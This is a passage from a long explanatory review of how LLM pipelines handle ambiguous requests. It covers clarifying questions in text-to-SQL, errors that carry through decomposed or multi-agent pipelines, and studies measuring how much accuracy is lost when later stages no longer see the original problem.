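| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.5% | 67.9% | 38.6% |

GPT-6 Sol wrote better SQL than GPT-5 but got fewer tasks right from start to finish, probably because it missed more ambiguities. However, in every task where GPT-5 found all the ambiguities the annotators had listed, it also listed others, and each extra one could lead to an unnecessary question for the user.

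### Looking for ambiguity in the question and in the queries

Some ambiguities are hard to notice until someone tries to write the query. In *Two Surfaces of Ambiguity*, a study for a workshop at the VLDB database conference, Liu and Erdelt (2026) compared two ways of finding them. They used 300 tasks from BIRD-Interact-Lite, a benchmark in which a language model plays the user and can answer questions. The tasks contain 1,550 labeled ambiguities.

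In the first method, flagging, a model lists every ambiguity it can find. In the second, the model writes ten different SQL queries, compares them, and writes questions about the differences. The table shows the percentage of ambiguities each method found with the open model GLM-4.5-Air.

| Type of ambiguity | Flagging | Comparing queries | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear goal, such as "top" | 94 | 82 | 96 |
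| A term fits several tables or columns | 87 | 70 | 96 |
| How to treat missing values | 21 | 35 | 41 |
| What to do with records that have no match in another table | 30 | 51 | 62 |
| How to round numbers | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| All 1,550 ambiguities | 61.5 | 59.8 | 70.1 |

Flagging was better at finding vague wording, while comparing queries revealed more of the choices the model made without mentioning them. In one task, the user wanted a priority score for each dynasty in a museum's collection. Flagging led to a question about which priority measure to use. Comparing queries led to a question about records that had no match in a related table and that some ways of combining tables would leave out.

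Using both methods found more ambiguities than using either alone for all four models tested, by 4.8 to 8.7 points. The division between the methods was not strict. For example, flagging was better at noticing an unspecified sort order, although that is also a choice about how to write the query.

A difference between sampled queries can reach a later stage and still have no effect, as happened with rounding. The sampled queries rounded differently in 44% of the tasks with a rounding ambiguity. In 87% of the cases where the method missed the ambiguity in those tasks, it produced no question about rounding, even though the model that compared the queries had the difference in its input.

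Liu and Erdelt then gave the questions to an agent that could use them while completing the tasks. With GLM-4.5-Air, the task score rose from 13.0 to 20.4 with flagging alone and to 20.2 with both methods. The other two models they tested this way gained less than a point from adding the second method. The agent could ask only about three of the roughly ten questions on its list, and the benchmark treats most of the additional ambiguities as unimportant to the result.

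### When to ask the user

A system doesn't always need to ask about an ambiguity it finds, because the database may resolve it. Hu and colleagues point out that "New York" could mean a city or a state, but if the database has a city column and no state column, there is only one way to look it up.

Running the candidate queries can also make a clarifying question unnecessary. *AmbiSQL* (2025) gives the example of "oldest user", which could refer to age or registration date. If both queries return the same person, the choice doesn't affect the answer. If the results differ, the system can sometimes show both. For the hotel question, a table with clearly labeled columns for stars and guest scores would cover every reading. A single total for "Fresno schools" is riskier, because the user can't tell whether it covers the city or the county.

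When these options don't work, the system can do as the triage agent does and ask a question when guessing would take more of the user's time, on average, than answering. If the system can ask only a few questions, it should start with those that could change the result most. Liu and Erdelt suggest this ranking but did not test it.

The form of the question matters too. Hu and colleagues compared free conversation with a panel of multiple-choice questions, with sliders for vague amounts such as a "high" transaction. With o4-mini and a simulated user, conversation led to the right result in 43.7% of tasks and the panel in 42.4%. But the panel required about half as much effort, based on how much text the simulated user read and wrote. When the user would answer only one question, conversation succeeded in 31.5% of tasks.

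### Tracing a wrong query to a stage

A system that can identify which stage caused an error can repeat that stage and keep the rest. *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation* (Mohr, Gandarela and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that does this. Separate stages choose the tables and columns, match values in the database, set up totals and output columns, define the filters, and write the SQL. The system then runs the query, and a language model checks it against the user's question. If there is a problem, a critic step identifies the stage responsible, and the system revises that stage's instructions and runs it again.

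For example, a request for employees "hired after 2019" might produce a query that includes those hired in 2019. The query runs, so the critic can find the error only by comparing the query with the request. The critic should then attribute the error to the stage that defines the filters.

With GPT-4 models, the full system scored 65.2% on BIRD. Removing the check against the user's question lowered the score to 58.2%, while removing the critic lowered it to 61.6%. This supports re-grounding the component that checks the query in the user's question. The contribution of the separate stages is less clear, because Mohr and colleagues report a score of 54.6% both for a version with stages but no repairs and for a version with no stages.

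Repeated repairs could also entrench an error. Mohr and colleagues found cases where an early round added a table or filter that didn't belong, and later rounds refined the query around it instead of removing it. On Spider, an easier benchmark, two small models lost 5 to 8 points between the third and sixth rounds. The check against the question can miss subtle departures from what the user meant.

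*MCI-SQL* (2026) instead attributed errors by hand in a different pipeline, assigning each one to the earliest stage that caused it. The stage that wrote the SQL had the highest error rate, mainly because of misunderstood business rules and wrong filters. Errors in the selection stage were mostly missed columns.

### When one clarification depends on another

Sometimes the answer to one question determines what the system should ask next. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built TIDE-Bench, a benchmark for such cases, in *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift*. In one example, a user asks which coaches had "disappointing seasons" between 2000 and 2010. The phrase could mean a losing record overall or poor results in away games. If the user means a losing record, the system still needs to know whether to count the team's whole season or only the games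 under that coach.

To confirm that two questions were linked, the benchmark's builders checked whether a different user answer to the first would change the second. If it wouldn't, they discarded the pair.

Each of the 12 models tested asked about both ambiguities in fewer than 5% of these tasks, and asking more often didn't help. Qwen2.5-72B asked at least one question in 60.1% of the tasks but covered both ambiguities in only 1.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked in 9.7% and covered both in 0.6%. Even when the conversation already included the answer to the first question, the models asked the second in only 1.2% to 13.8% of tasks.

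Claude Sonnet 4.6 nevertheless produced the right result in 35.9% of the tasks, the best score of the 12. It asked questions in only 9.7%, so it must have been right without asking in at least 26%. Its default readings were often the intended ones, but a user could not easily tell these cases from the others.

Linked questions are also a problem for a panel that shows every choice at once, because some choices may make sense only after a particular answer. The panel would have to update its questions as the user responds.

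An error in the second choice can persist after the user changes the request. In the coaching example, both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B correctly took "disappointing" to mean a losing record. They then used the coach's own games without asking, although the user meant the team's whole season. When the user asked to see all years, both models removed the date limit but kept using the coach's own games, so the new query was also wrong.

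## Splitting a question or task into parts

In the coaching example, the system had to settle what "disappointing" meant before it could determine which games to count. Many requests have steps that depend on each other like this. A planner, usually a language model, breaks such a request into smaller parts. The parts can form a sequence, in which each sub-question builds on the previous answer. They can also run in parallel, with several workers doing separate sub-tasks before another stage combines the results.

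When a pipeline answers the parts in sequence, it commits to a reading early, because the first answer shapes every later search. When workers handle the parts in parallel, the planner may leave a detail open without flagging it, and each worker then decides it independently. The resulting parts can fail to fit together even if each is sound on its own.

### When later searches drift

To find out which of two films has the director who was born first, a system must identify both directors, look up their birth dates and compare them. If it settles on the wrong director, the next search can work correctly and still return the wrong person's birth date.

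*How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* tested how rephrasing a question affects systems that decide when to search and what to search for. Twelve annotators wrote two new versions of each of 600 questions. In one test with QwQ-32B, an open model from 2025, accuracy on multi-step questions was 59.2% with the original wording, 45.8% with random spelling errors and 43.4% with the annotators' versions.

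One question compared the directors of *The Adventures of Priscilla, Queen of the Desert* and *Harvest: 3,000 Years*. The table shows what QwQ-32B looked for at each step.

| Search | Original wording | Human version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Director of *Priscilla* | Director of *Priscilla* |
| 2 | Director of *Harvest* | Director of *Harvest* |
| 3 | Birth year of the director of *Harvest* | Director of *Harvest* again |
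| 4 | Birth year of Giuliano Carnimeo | Korean director of *Harvest* |

All four searches returned at least one relevant document with the original wording, but only the first two did with the human version. *Harvest* is an Ethiopian film, so adding "Korean" misdirected the last search. The original sequence had also gone wrong, because the Italian director Giuliano Carnimeo made neither film. The study still counts that search as a success, so its measure of failed searches misses some wrong sub-questions.

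The human version may also have changed the question. It begins "Who was born first", which seems to ask for a person instead of a film. The study counts an answer as right if it contains the expected text, so a system that read the question this way could name the right director and get no credit. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from rephrasings that introduced an ambiguity.

The study proposes that unusual wording makes the sub-questions drift, so the searches miss the documents they need and the final answer is wrong. Its evidence is a set of correlations on a scale from −1 to 1. The more the sub-questions resembled the original ones, the less the retrieved documents differed (−0.75) and the less often the searches missed relevant documents (−0.35). The first correlation is strong but unsurprising, since different search terms usually return different documents. Missed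 documents were only weakly correlated with changes in accuracy (−0.20). A hard question could also cause both the drift and the wrong answer.

Rephrasing a question can affect what a model does even before the first sub-question. For one model, the human rephrasings changed whether it chose to search at all in up to 55% of cases.

### Training a system to check its steps

*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) describes a failure by an earlier system, ReasonRAG, on a question that required going from the television network NBC to its rival CBS and then to a date. ReasonRAG searched for NBC at the step that called for CBS, repeated the same search four times and then made up an answer.

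PRO-Step is a training method that discourages such steps. It works as follows:

1. A large model reads complete runs of a search system, along with the right answers, and labels each step good or bad. Confusing two names is bad, and so is repeating a failed search. Trying a different search after a failure is good.
2. A smaller model, the checker, learns from these labels to judge a step without knowing the right answer.
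3. The search system tries several possible next steps at each point in a question, and each step gets a score.
4. Training then makes the system more likely to take the higher-scoring steps.

The score of a step s is

V(s) = Q(s) + 0.3 × r(s)

where Q(s) reflects how well things went further along that path, and r(s) is 1 if the checker approves the step and 0 if it does not. A system that trains on Q alone can learn bad habits from lucky runs, in which a poor search happened to lead to the right answer. The checker counts against those steps.

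The finished system answers questions without the checker, so there is no second model to catch the switch from CBS to NBC. Any benefit has to come from improvements in how the system itself answers questions.

The step checks modestly raised the share of answers that exactly matched the expected one, from 32.7% to 34.5% across five sets of questions. Raising the checker's weight from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered that share to 31.4%, which is worse than having no checks. Kim and colleagues appear to have chosen 0.3 based on results from the same five sets, which would make the gain look somewhat larger than it is.

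The labels are also uncertain. When Claude Opus 4.7 labeled a sample of steps under the same rules, it agreed with the original labels on 91% of the final answers but only 77% of the searches. Judging whether a search was a sensible next step is harder than judging whether an answer was right.

The NBC example is weak evidence of how the two systems compare overall. ReasonRAG had also received rewards for individual steps, although these depended on the final answer. In a test on 1,500 questions, 21.6% of ReasonRAG's right answers came after at least one flawed step, compared with 26.8% for PRO-Step. That difference in percentages could be due to chance, and PRO-Step got more questions right (474 against 430).

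### Recovering after a bad search

A version of PRO-Step without the step checks reached 40.3% of its correct answers after at least one flawed step. Kim and colleagues treat such answers as lucky. Some probably were, but others may be recoveries, in which the system detected that a search had failed and tried a better one. The count doesn't separate the two, and the labeling rules also mark a step as flawed if it merely adds nothing new.

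Their results for failed first searches give clearer evidence of recovery. On 2,945 of the 12,576 multi-step questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA, PRO-Step's first search missed the passage it needed, but a later search found it. The system answered 52.8% of these questions correctly, close to the 54.6% it achieved when the first search succeeded. Finding the passage late seems to have done little harm, although the two groups contain different questions. Search-R1, a system trained with rewards only for correct final answers, answered 47.4% correctly when it found the passage late.

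Finding the passage at all was the larger problem. Judging by the counts, when the first search missed it, later searches found it only a little over a third of the time.

PRO-Step scored 44.1% overall on this set, which implies that it also got about 30% of the remaining questions right, even though none of its searches had found the passage. Some of these questions, like the film question, offer a choice between two answers, so a guess will often be right. A right final answer is therefore weak evidence that the sub-questions were right.

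### How parallel workers fill the same gap

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a system in which a lead agent plans the research and assigns sub-tasks to several subagents. The subagents search at the same time and report back to the lead agent, which combines their findings.

In early versions, the lead agent could give short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others investigated supply chains in 2025. The instruction could reasonably refer to either period. Because the subagents could not coordinate, they could choose different periods or duplicate each other's work.

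A simple calculation shows how often this could happen. Suppose an instruction has two readings, and each of three workers independently picks the more common one with probability 0.9. The chance that all three agree is

0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73

so in about 27% of cases, the workers would use different readings. If the planner instead chooses the common reading and states it in every instruction, the workers have no gap to fill. This prevents the clash, but it does nothing for a user who meant the other reading, because all three parts would then be wrong in the same way. Workers that run on the same model probably agree more often than this calculation assumes.

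In research tasks, some disagreement between subagents can be useful. If one reports on 2021 and another on 2025, the lead agent has evidence that its instruction was ambiguous. It can then reread the user's request, cover both periods or start more subagents. This resembles the sampling method of Finkel and colleagues, except that the readings vary by accident. If all the subagents choose 2025, the lead agent gets no such evidence, and their agreement may look like confirmation.

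Anthropic fixed the problem by having the lead agent write fuller instructions, which now state the goal, the output format, the tools and sources to use, and where each sub-task ends. The company does not report how much this change helped on its own.

With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system outperformed Claude Opus 4 working alone by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. That task suits parallel work because the search for one company's board doesn't depend on the search for another's.

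Some of that gain probably comes from doing more work. Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with about 4 times for a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. When Tran and Kiela gave a single model and a multi-agent system the same budget of reasoning tokens, the single model usually did slightly better. The tasks and models differed, but the contrast suggests that much of the advantage of parallel work comes from being able to use more tokens.

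### When the parts have to fit together

Differences between workers cause more problems when they are building something than when they are doing research. Anthropic considered its multi-agent approach a poor fit for tasks with many dependencies between agents, such as most coding.

The software company Cognition made a broader case against the design in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, also from June 2025. Its example is a request for a copy of the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird flies between green pipes. One worker is assigned the background and produces scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros. Another builds a bird that doesn't move like the one in Flappy Bird. The stage that combines the parts then has to make them work together.

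Showing both workers the original request would tell them which game to copy, but Cognition argues that they could still choose different visual styles. Neither worker would notice the mismatch by checking its own part against the request, because the request allows either style. The workers would have to see each other's decisions, or the planner would have to choose the style beforehand. Cognition recommended a single agent that does the parts in order and keeps its earlier decisions in view. The game is an illustration, not a measured result.

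### Plans that record what depends on what

A planner can also combine both forms, running independent sub-questions in parallel and holding back those that need an earlier answer. *When RAG Meets Query Planning* (Xu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, PlanRAG. One of its example questions asks for the name of a scientific chronology, a record of past environmental conditions, whose last year is the year the writer of an early Christian hymn died.

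PlanRAG splits this question into sub-questions that each ask for one fact, such as "Which authors passed away around the middle of the 5th century?" On its own, that sub-question would match authors who never wrote a hymn. PlanRAG reconnects the sub-questions by arranging them in a tree. It answers the lowest ones first, in parallel, and uses their answers to rewrite those above them. In a timing test, running sub-questions in parallel cut the average time from 18.7 to 7.3 seconds.

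In a manual check of 100 requests, 98.5% of the planner's sub-questions were correct. But when the planner judged that one sub-question depended on another, it was right only 83.1% of the time. Checking only the sub-questions would miss most of these dependency mistakes.

Xu and colleagues attribute 36% of the final errors to planning, mainly to dependencies that the planner missed. In another 19%, the system answered the individual sub-questions correctly but combined the answers into a wrong conclusion.

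To see how errors spread, they damaged one stage at a time on 100 requests. They deleted sub-questions at random, randomized the planner's judgments about how sub-questions were related, or replaced search results with irrelevant text. The table shows the accuracy of the final answers.

| Share damaged | Sub-questions deleted | Relations changed | Search results replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 27.7% | 27.7% |
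| 10% | 24.8% | 25.2% | 24.5% |
| 20% | 22.8% | 23.1% | 21.8% |
| 30% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.7% |

Accuracy fell much more gradually than it would have if PlanRAG needed every sub-question to get an answer right. When each sub-question has a 30% chance of deletion, a plan with six has a 0.7⁶, or 12%, chance of surviving intact. If all six were needed, accuracy would have dropped to about 3%, but it was 19.4%, so the system must often have reached the right answer from an incomplete plan.

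A basic system that searched once without a plan scored 17.5% on the full dataset. The noise test used only a sample, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that damaging 30% of a stage removed most of the benefit of planning. Some of that benefit may come from GPT-4o-mini, which did the planning and rewriting, while a smaller Llama model wrote the answers.

A pipeline also recovers more easily from random damage than from a wrong reading. Deleting one sub-question does not change the others, and irrelevant text is often easy to recognize. If the planner had interpreted "chronology" as a history book, several sub-questions would have shared the mistake, and the searches could have returned relevant-looking documents for all of them.

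### How much to blame the first stage

The dashboard system from the opening section can show how often an early mistake decides the result. Its first stage finds the right chart, and its second finds an item in that chart. Zhang and colleagues compared the outcomes for 414 requests.

| First stage | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Found the chart (376) | 226 | 150 |
| Missed the chart (38) | 14 | 24 |

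The final answer was right 60% of the time when the first stage found the chart and 37% of the time when it did not. Still, the first stage had found the chart in 150 of the 174 cases where the final answer was wrong.

Attributing each failure to the earliest stage that made a mistake, as *MCI-SQL* did, would assign 24 of the 174 failures, or 14%, to the first stage. But when the first stage did find the chart, 40% of requests still failed. At that rate, about 15 of the 38 requests with a missed chart would have failed anyway, so the misses may have caused only about nine additional failures.

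The same rule also leaves out some of the harm the first stage does. In 135 of the 150 failures after a correct first stage, the second stage also failed when it received the exact chart. In the other 15, it succeeded with the exact chart, so the failure came from a small difference in the first stage's crop, which was close enough to count as correct.

A better test is to supply the correct first-stage output, as researchers did with hand-made parse trees. Given the exact chart for every request, the second stage got 252 right, compared with 240 for the full system, so a perfect first stage would have raised accuracy only from 58% to 61%. Most of the room for improvement was in the second stage, which had particular trouble with small or thin targets. On the test set, the full system found the right item in 46 of 61 requests about bar charts but only 7 of 27 about line charts.

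These proportions might be quite different for ambiguous requests. The annotators had to write requests that identified a single chart, so the first stage seldom had to choose between two plausible readings. Still, the numbers show why a wrong answer from a pipeline does not establish that the first stage misread the request.

Whether splitting helps still depends on how good the first stage is. Zhang and colleagues also gave other models the test requests, both whole and in two steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right chart 82% of the time, and its accuracy rose from 20.1% to 30.8% when it worked in two steps. Qwen3-VL-Plus found the right chart only 19% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 8.0% to 4.2%.

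## What is lost when a stage sees only the previous stage's message

The test on the dashboard system replaced the first stage's output with a correct one. Two September 2026 studies by Bu, Peng and colleagues instead change only whether later stages can see the original problem. *The Decomposition Tax* measures how much accuracy a pipeline loses when each stage receives only the previous stage's message. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* adds an error to the first stage's message and measures how much the later stages recover.

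Both studies use mathematics problems, which are not ambiguous, and open-weight models (which anyone can download) with at most 24 billion parameters. They measure how information is lost and recovered, but do not directly measure misreading.

### Measuring the loss

The main pipeline in *The Decomposition Tax* has four stages. The first lists the numbers in a problem and what the problem asks for, the second turns them into arithmetic expressions, and the last gives the answer in a fixed format. Bu and colleagues ran two versions of it. In the strict version, each stage after the first receives only the previous stage's output. In the re-grounded version, each stage also receives the original problem. The model, the instructions and the limit on output length stay the same. The decomposition tax is the difference between the two:

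tax = accuracy with re-grounding − accuracy without re-grounding

The experiment covered 21 models from nine organizations and two sets of problems. GSM-Hard contains school word problems with unusually large numbers, and MATH-500 covers more advanced topics. In each test, both versions of the pipeline received the same 200 problems.

Re-grounding made the largest difference for Google's Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, where the strict pipeline solved 15.0% of the problems and the re-grounded one solved 55.5%, a difference of 40.5 points. A single call to the same model, with the whole problem in view, solved 79.5%, so re-grounding closed 63% of the gap between the strict pipeline and a single call. The median share closed was also 63% across the 322 tests in which a single call led by more than five points.

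Most models lost something. Of the 20 models that ran the four-stage pipeline at the standard output limit, 17 had a tax clearly above zero on MATH-500, and 16 did on GSM-Hard. The three newest models tested all lost accuracy on MATH-500 too:

| Model | Strict pipeline | Re-grounded pipeline | One call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% |
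| Granite 4.1 8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

Gemma 4 12B can evidently solve most of these problems, so its 45.0% score in the strict pipeline is due more to what the messages left out than to a lack of mathematical ability.

### What the messages leave out

A pipeline might receive this problem: "Ana and Ben have 30 apples together, and Ana has 12 more than Ben. How many does Ana have?" The answer is 21. A first stage that lists the numbers and the question might write "30 apples, 12 apples, find Ana's apples". Every item on the list is accurate, but the list omits that 12 is the difference between Ana's and Ben's apples. It therefore fits several different problems, and the next stage could easily subtract 12 from 30 and get 18. A message that leaves out information can make a request ambiguous even when the original had only one reading.

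Bu and colleagues tested a simple remedy in a three-stage pipeline. One version of the first stage's instructions asked only for the numbers and the question, while another also asked for "every relationship stated between them". They tried each version with list output and with prose output. The table shows the tax for Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, in percentage points.

| What the first stage passes on | As prose | As a list |
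|---|---|---|
| Numbers and the question | 11.5 | 36.5 |
| Numbers, relationships and the question | 4.5 | 7.0 |

When the output was a list, asking for the relationships cut the tax from 36.5 to 7.0 points. It also lowered the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. The tax also shrinks if accuracy with re-grounding falls, so a lower tax doesn't by itself mean the pipeline is more accurate.

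Part of the 36.5 points probably comes from an instruction that asks for "the numerical quantities given", when many advanced problems depend on more than their numbers. Rewording the three-stage pipeline's instructions to avoid mathematical terms cut the tax by 11.5 to 35 points for each of the seven models that had one. But in a four-stage pipeline, the same kind of rewording raised Gemma 3 12B's tax from 35.5 to 45.0 points.

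The format of a message can also greatly affect accuracy. *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) tested a pipeline with five roles, all played by a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. When the roles exchanged messages in JSON, a structured format that software can read easily, accuracy was more than 30 percent lower than with plain text. But in *The Decomposition Tax*, using a list instead of prose made little difference for three of the four models tested on GSM-Hard.

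### Testing whether longer prompts explain the gain

Re-grounding makes each prompt longer, and the extra length alone might improve accuracy. To test this, Bu and colleagues blanked out all but at most one word of the problem, keeping the layout and the number of words. The blanked text added at least 60% as many tokens as real re-grounding did, but the three models tested were 0.5 to 1 point less accurate than in the strict pipeline. The improvement from re-grounding therefore came from the content of the problem, not the length of the prompt.

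This control covered only GSM-Hard, although the largest tax was on MATH-500. No experiment tested how well the strict pipeline would do if it used the extra tokens for something else, such as a second attempt.

Showing the stages half of the problem recovered almost none of the full benefit, and showing three quarters recovered between 15% and 40% of it. An excerpt can omit the one relationship that a calculation needs, so a system that trims the original request to save space may lose much of the benefit of re-grounding.

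### Which stage should see the problem again

Bu and colleagues tested whether a system that can show the original problem to only one later stage should choose the earliest, so that every stage after it benefits. In their pipeline, the first stage restates the problem in full, the second condenses the restatement into a list of numbers and a question, and the third solves the problem from that list. The information is lost between the second and third stages.

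Re-grounding the solving stage worked better than re-grounding the condensing stage for all seven models on both benchmarks. For Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, re-grounding only the solving stage raised accuracy by 23.5 points, nearly as much as the 25.0 points from re-grounding every stage, while re-grounding only the condensing stage lowered it by 2.5 points. Re-grounding only the condensing stage lowered accuracy for all seven models on MATH-500, by 0.5 to 7 points, but for only three on GSM-Hard.

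The condensing stage already had a full restatement, so seeing the problem again added little new information. Its instructions still limited its output to numbers and a question, and by the data processing inequality, the solving stage could not recover from that list anything the list left out. The experiment does not explain why the extra text usually did slight harm.

The same applies to the employee who asked for the Phoenix project's results excluding the one-off grant. If the rewriter omits the exclusion, a later stage needs the original question. Showing it to the rewriter again would not help, because the rewriter already had it. Re-grounding has to supply whatever the previous stage's message left out, which in the hotel example is the full list of columns, not the user's question.

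### Predictions that failed

Bu and colleagues recorded predictions in dated files before scoring them, and several were wrong. They expected half of the problem to recover at least 30% of the tax, but it did not for any of the three models. On GSM-Hard, they expected the choice of what to pass on to matter at least twice as much as the format, but this held for at most one of four models. They also expected the stage right after the first interface to benefit most from re-grounding when the loss occurs at that interface, but the next two stages benefited about equally.

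The most important failure was that of a rule for predicting which stage would lose accuracy. In earlier comparisons, a stage told only to write out expressions had usually lost more accuracy than one free to reason again. Under the rule, a stage free to reason would lose none at all. To test this, the researchers recorded their predictions before running two new pipelines, one of which had two identical lossy interfaces, one before each kind of stage. The table shows how many points re-grounding each stage alone added on GSM-Hard.

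| Model | Stage that only writes expressions | Stage free to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.0 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 24.5 |
| Phi-4 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The stage that should have lost nothing under the rule lost more on every model. Bu and colleagues suggest that the loss falls mainly on whichever stage does most of the reasoning. In this pipeline, that stage was also the one free to reason, so the test cannot separate the two explanations. To find out which stage needs the original problem, a builder has to give it to one stage at a time and measure the result.

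For Gemma 4 12B on MATH-500, the tax depended far more on the freedom to reason than on what the interface kept. The older models usually showed the opposite pattern, which the researchers had also expected to find in newer models.

The project was originally meant to test a method for automatically choosing which stages to re-ground. Bu and colleagues never scored its main predictions and withdrew them after the experiments ended, and their own data contradict several of them. This is a reason to be cautious about the more detailed explanations of the tax, but much less reason to doubt that the tax exists, because they measured it directly by comparing the strict and re-grounded versions.

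### Recovering from an error in the first stage

In the re-derivability study, Bu and colleagues test what happens when the first stage passes on something false. Their main pipeline has four stages, which extract the numbers, set up the calculation, compute it and format the answer. In each faulty run, they add a false intermediate step and a wrong answer to the first stage's message. They then show the original problem to none, one, two or all three of the later stages, starting with the one that receives that message.

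Re-derivability is their term for how much of what a stage needs it can rebuild from the original problem. To measure recovery, they compare each faulty run with a run that has no fault but the same number of re-grounded stages:

retention = accuracy with the fault / accuracy without the fault

Retention of 100% would mean the fault did no harm. The table shows results for four models, each tested on the same 120 GSM-Hard problems.

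| Model | Accuracy with fault, no stage re-grounded | Accuracy with fault, three re-grounded | Retention, none re-grounded | Retention, one re-grounded | Retention, three re-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.8% | 60.0% | 36.8% | 76.2% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 57.5% | 28.9% | 70.5% | 71.1% |
| Phi-4 | 19.2% | 58.3% | 23.0% | 66.7% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.3% | 36.7% | 66.7% | 86.1% | 95.7% |

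Re-grounding one stage produced most of the recovery and, for Qwen3-14B, added only about 60 tokens to the 918 the pipeline used per problem. Re-grounding a second stage raised this model's accuracy from 53.3% to 60.0% with the fault and from 70.0% to 86.7% without it. Retention fell because accuracy rose more without the fault than with it.

Llama's high retention does not show that it resisted the fault well, because its pipeline solved only 38.3% of the problems even with no fault and every later stage re-grounded, and the test could not detect any harm from the fault. The other three models still lost about 30% of their accuracy after full re-grounding, so they missed the 90% retention target that Bu and colleagues had set.

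A control that blanked out words in the problem again showed that the problem's content mattered. Retention was measured against the accuracy of the fully re-grounded pipeline without the fault. For Qwen3-14B, it was 22.1% with every word blank, 43.3% with half of the words visible and 69.2% with the full text. Phi-4 did much worse with the blanked prompts than with the full ones, even though the blanked prompts were slightly longer. Showing half of the problem helped here but recovered almost nothing in *The Decomposition Tax*, so the value of an excerpt seems to depend on the pipeline and the kind of error.

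An extra stage that inspected the earlier work also needed to see the original problem. Accuracy was 36 to 61 points higher when the inspector could see the problem than when it could not. On the two Qwen models, an inspector that could not see the problem never changed whether an answer was right. When there was no fault to find, adding this inspector lowered Phi-4's accuracy by 19.2 points and Llama's by 13.3.

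Bu and colleagues fixed their analysis plan on September 12, after tabulating the main accuracy curves for all four models. They chose the statistical tests before running any, but what they had seen could have influenced their choice of models, thresholds and main comparisons, so they do not call the study preregistered. The plan's two main comparisons cover the number of re-grounded stages and the blanked text. The inspector results and the tests of full message history and of a shorter pipeline are exploratory.

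### Why the full message history also carries the error

Bu and colleagues tested giving each stage every earlier message, but not the original problem. With the fault and no re-grounding, retention was 21% to 28% across all four models, no better than when each stage received only the previous message. Adding the original problem to the history raised retention to 66% to 71%.

The message history could not replace the original problem because the first message was wrong and every later message built on it. Passing on more of the history repeated the error without adding an independent source to check it against. In the Phoenix example, "Phoenix office" might appear in the rewritten question, the search query and the draft answer. A later stage could treat these as three pieces of evidence, although all three come from one choice by the rewriter.

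The history can still help when the first message is sound. In that case, it raised the strict pipeline's accuracy with Qwen3-14B from 56.7% to 78.3%, probably because later stages could go back to details that an intermediate stage had dropped. It made little difference for Qwen3-8B and Phi-4.

Widely used software for building agents normally gives each stage more than the previous message. AutoGen, for example, passes on the message history, and its group chat also includes the original task. Less may be lost in such systems than in pipelines that pass on only the previous message, unless a length limit or a custom design removes the task.

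### Pipelines compared with one direct call

Re-grounding repaired much of the damage in both studies, but it seldom made a pipeline better than a single call. In *The Decomposition Tax*, the re-grounded four-stage pipeline beat a single call in only 17 of 104 tests and was 12 points less accurate on average. Some single calls ran out of tokens before finishing, so the comparison may understate their advantage.

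The re-derivability study also tested a pipeline with three stages: understanding the problem, solving it and giving the answer. The table shows accuracy without the fault and without re-grounding.

| Model | Four stages | Three stages | One call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7% | 85.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Phi-4 | 83.3% | 80.8% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.0% | 46.7% | 51.7% |

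The three-stage pipeline roughly matched a single call. None of the four differences between them was large enough to rule out chance, and they did not all point the same way. A likely reason is that one stage did all of the solving, and the restatement it received had lost very little of the original problem. Showing the original problem to the later stages changed accuracy by no more than 2.5 points when there was no fault.

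Despite this good performance, the three-stage pipeline retained only 4% to 23% of its accuracy when the first message was wrong and there was no re-grounding. If a first stage is usually reliable, the later stages may depend on it completely, and tests on ordinary inputs would not show this.

A stronger model can make a pipeline nearly as accurate as a single call, but the pipeline still costs more. On the harder tasks in *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (2026), one call to a strong model succeeded in 90.2% of runs, while two pipelines with three roles succeeded in 89.4% and 87.8%. Both pipelines cost about three times as much as the single call per solved task. A cheaper pipeline that mixed models succeeded in 77.3% of runs.

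These results fit those of Tran and Kiela, who found that a single model usually did at least as well as a chain with the same budget of reasoning tokens. But the mathematics problems fit easily into one prompt, and they don't test the main reasons for splitting a task, such as long inputs, separate tools or limits on what each component may access.

### What carries over to ambiguous requests

The findings probably apply best to requests that lose a detail between stages. Dropping the instruction to exclude the one-off grant, for example, is similar to leaving a relationship out of a list of numbers.

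A wrong reading is harder to repair because the rewriter already had the user's words when it chose the Phoenix office. If a later stage receives the same words and no new evidence, its best guess is still the office. Re-grounding could help the answer writer only because it also has search results that favor the project.

For the same reason, a decomposition tax near zero would not show that a pipeline interprets requests correctly. If the strict and re-grounded versions both make the mistake of answering about the office, the tax is zero.

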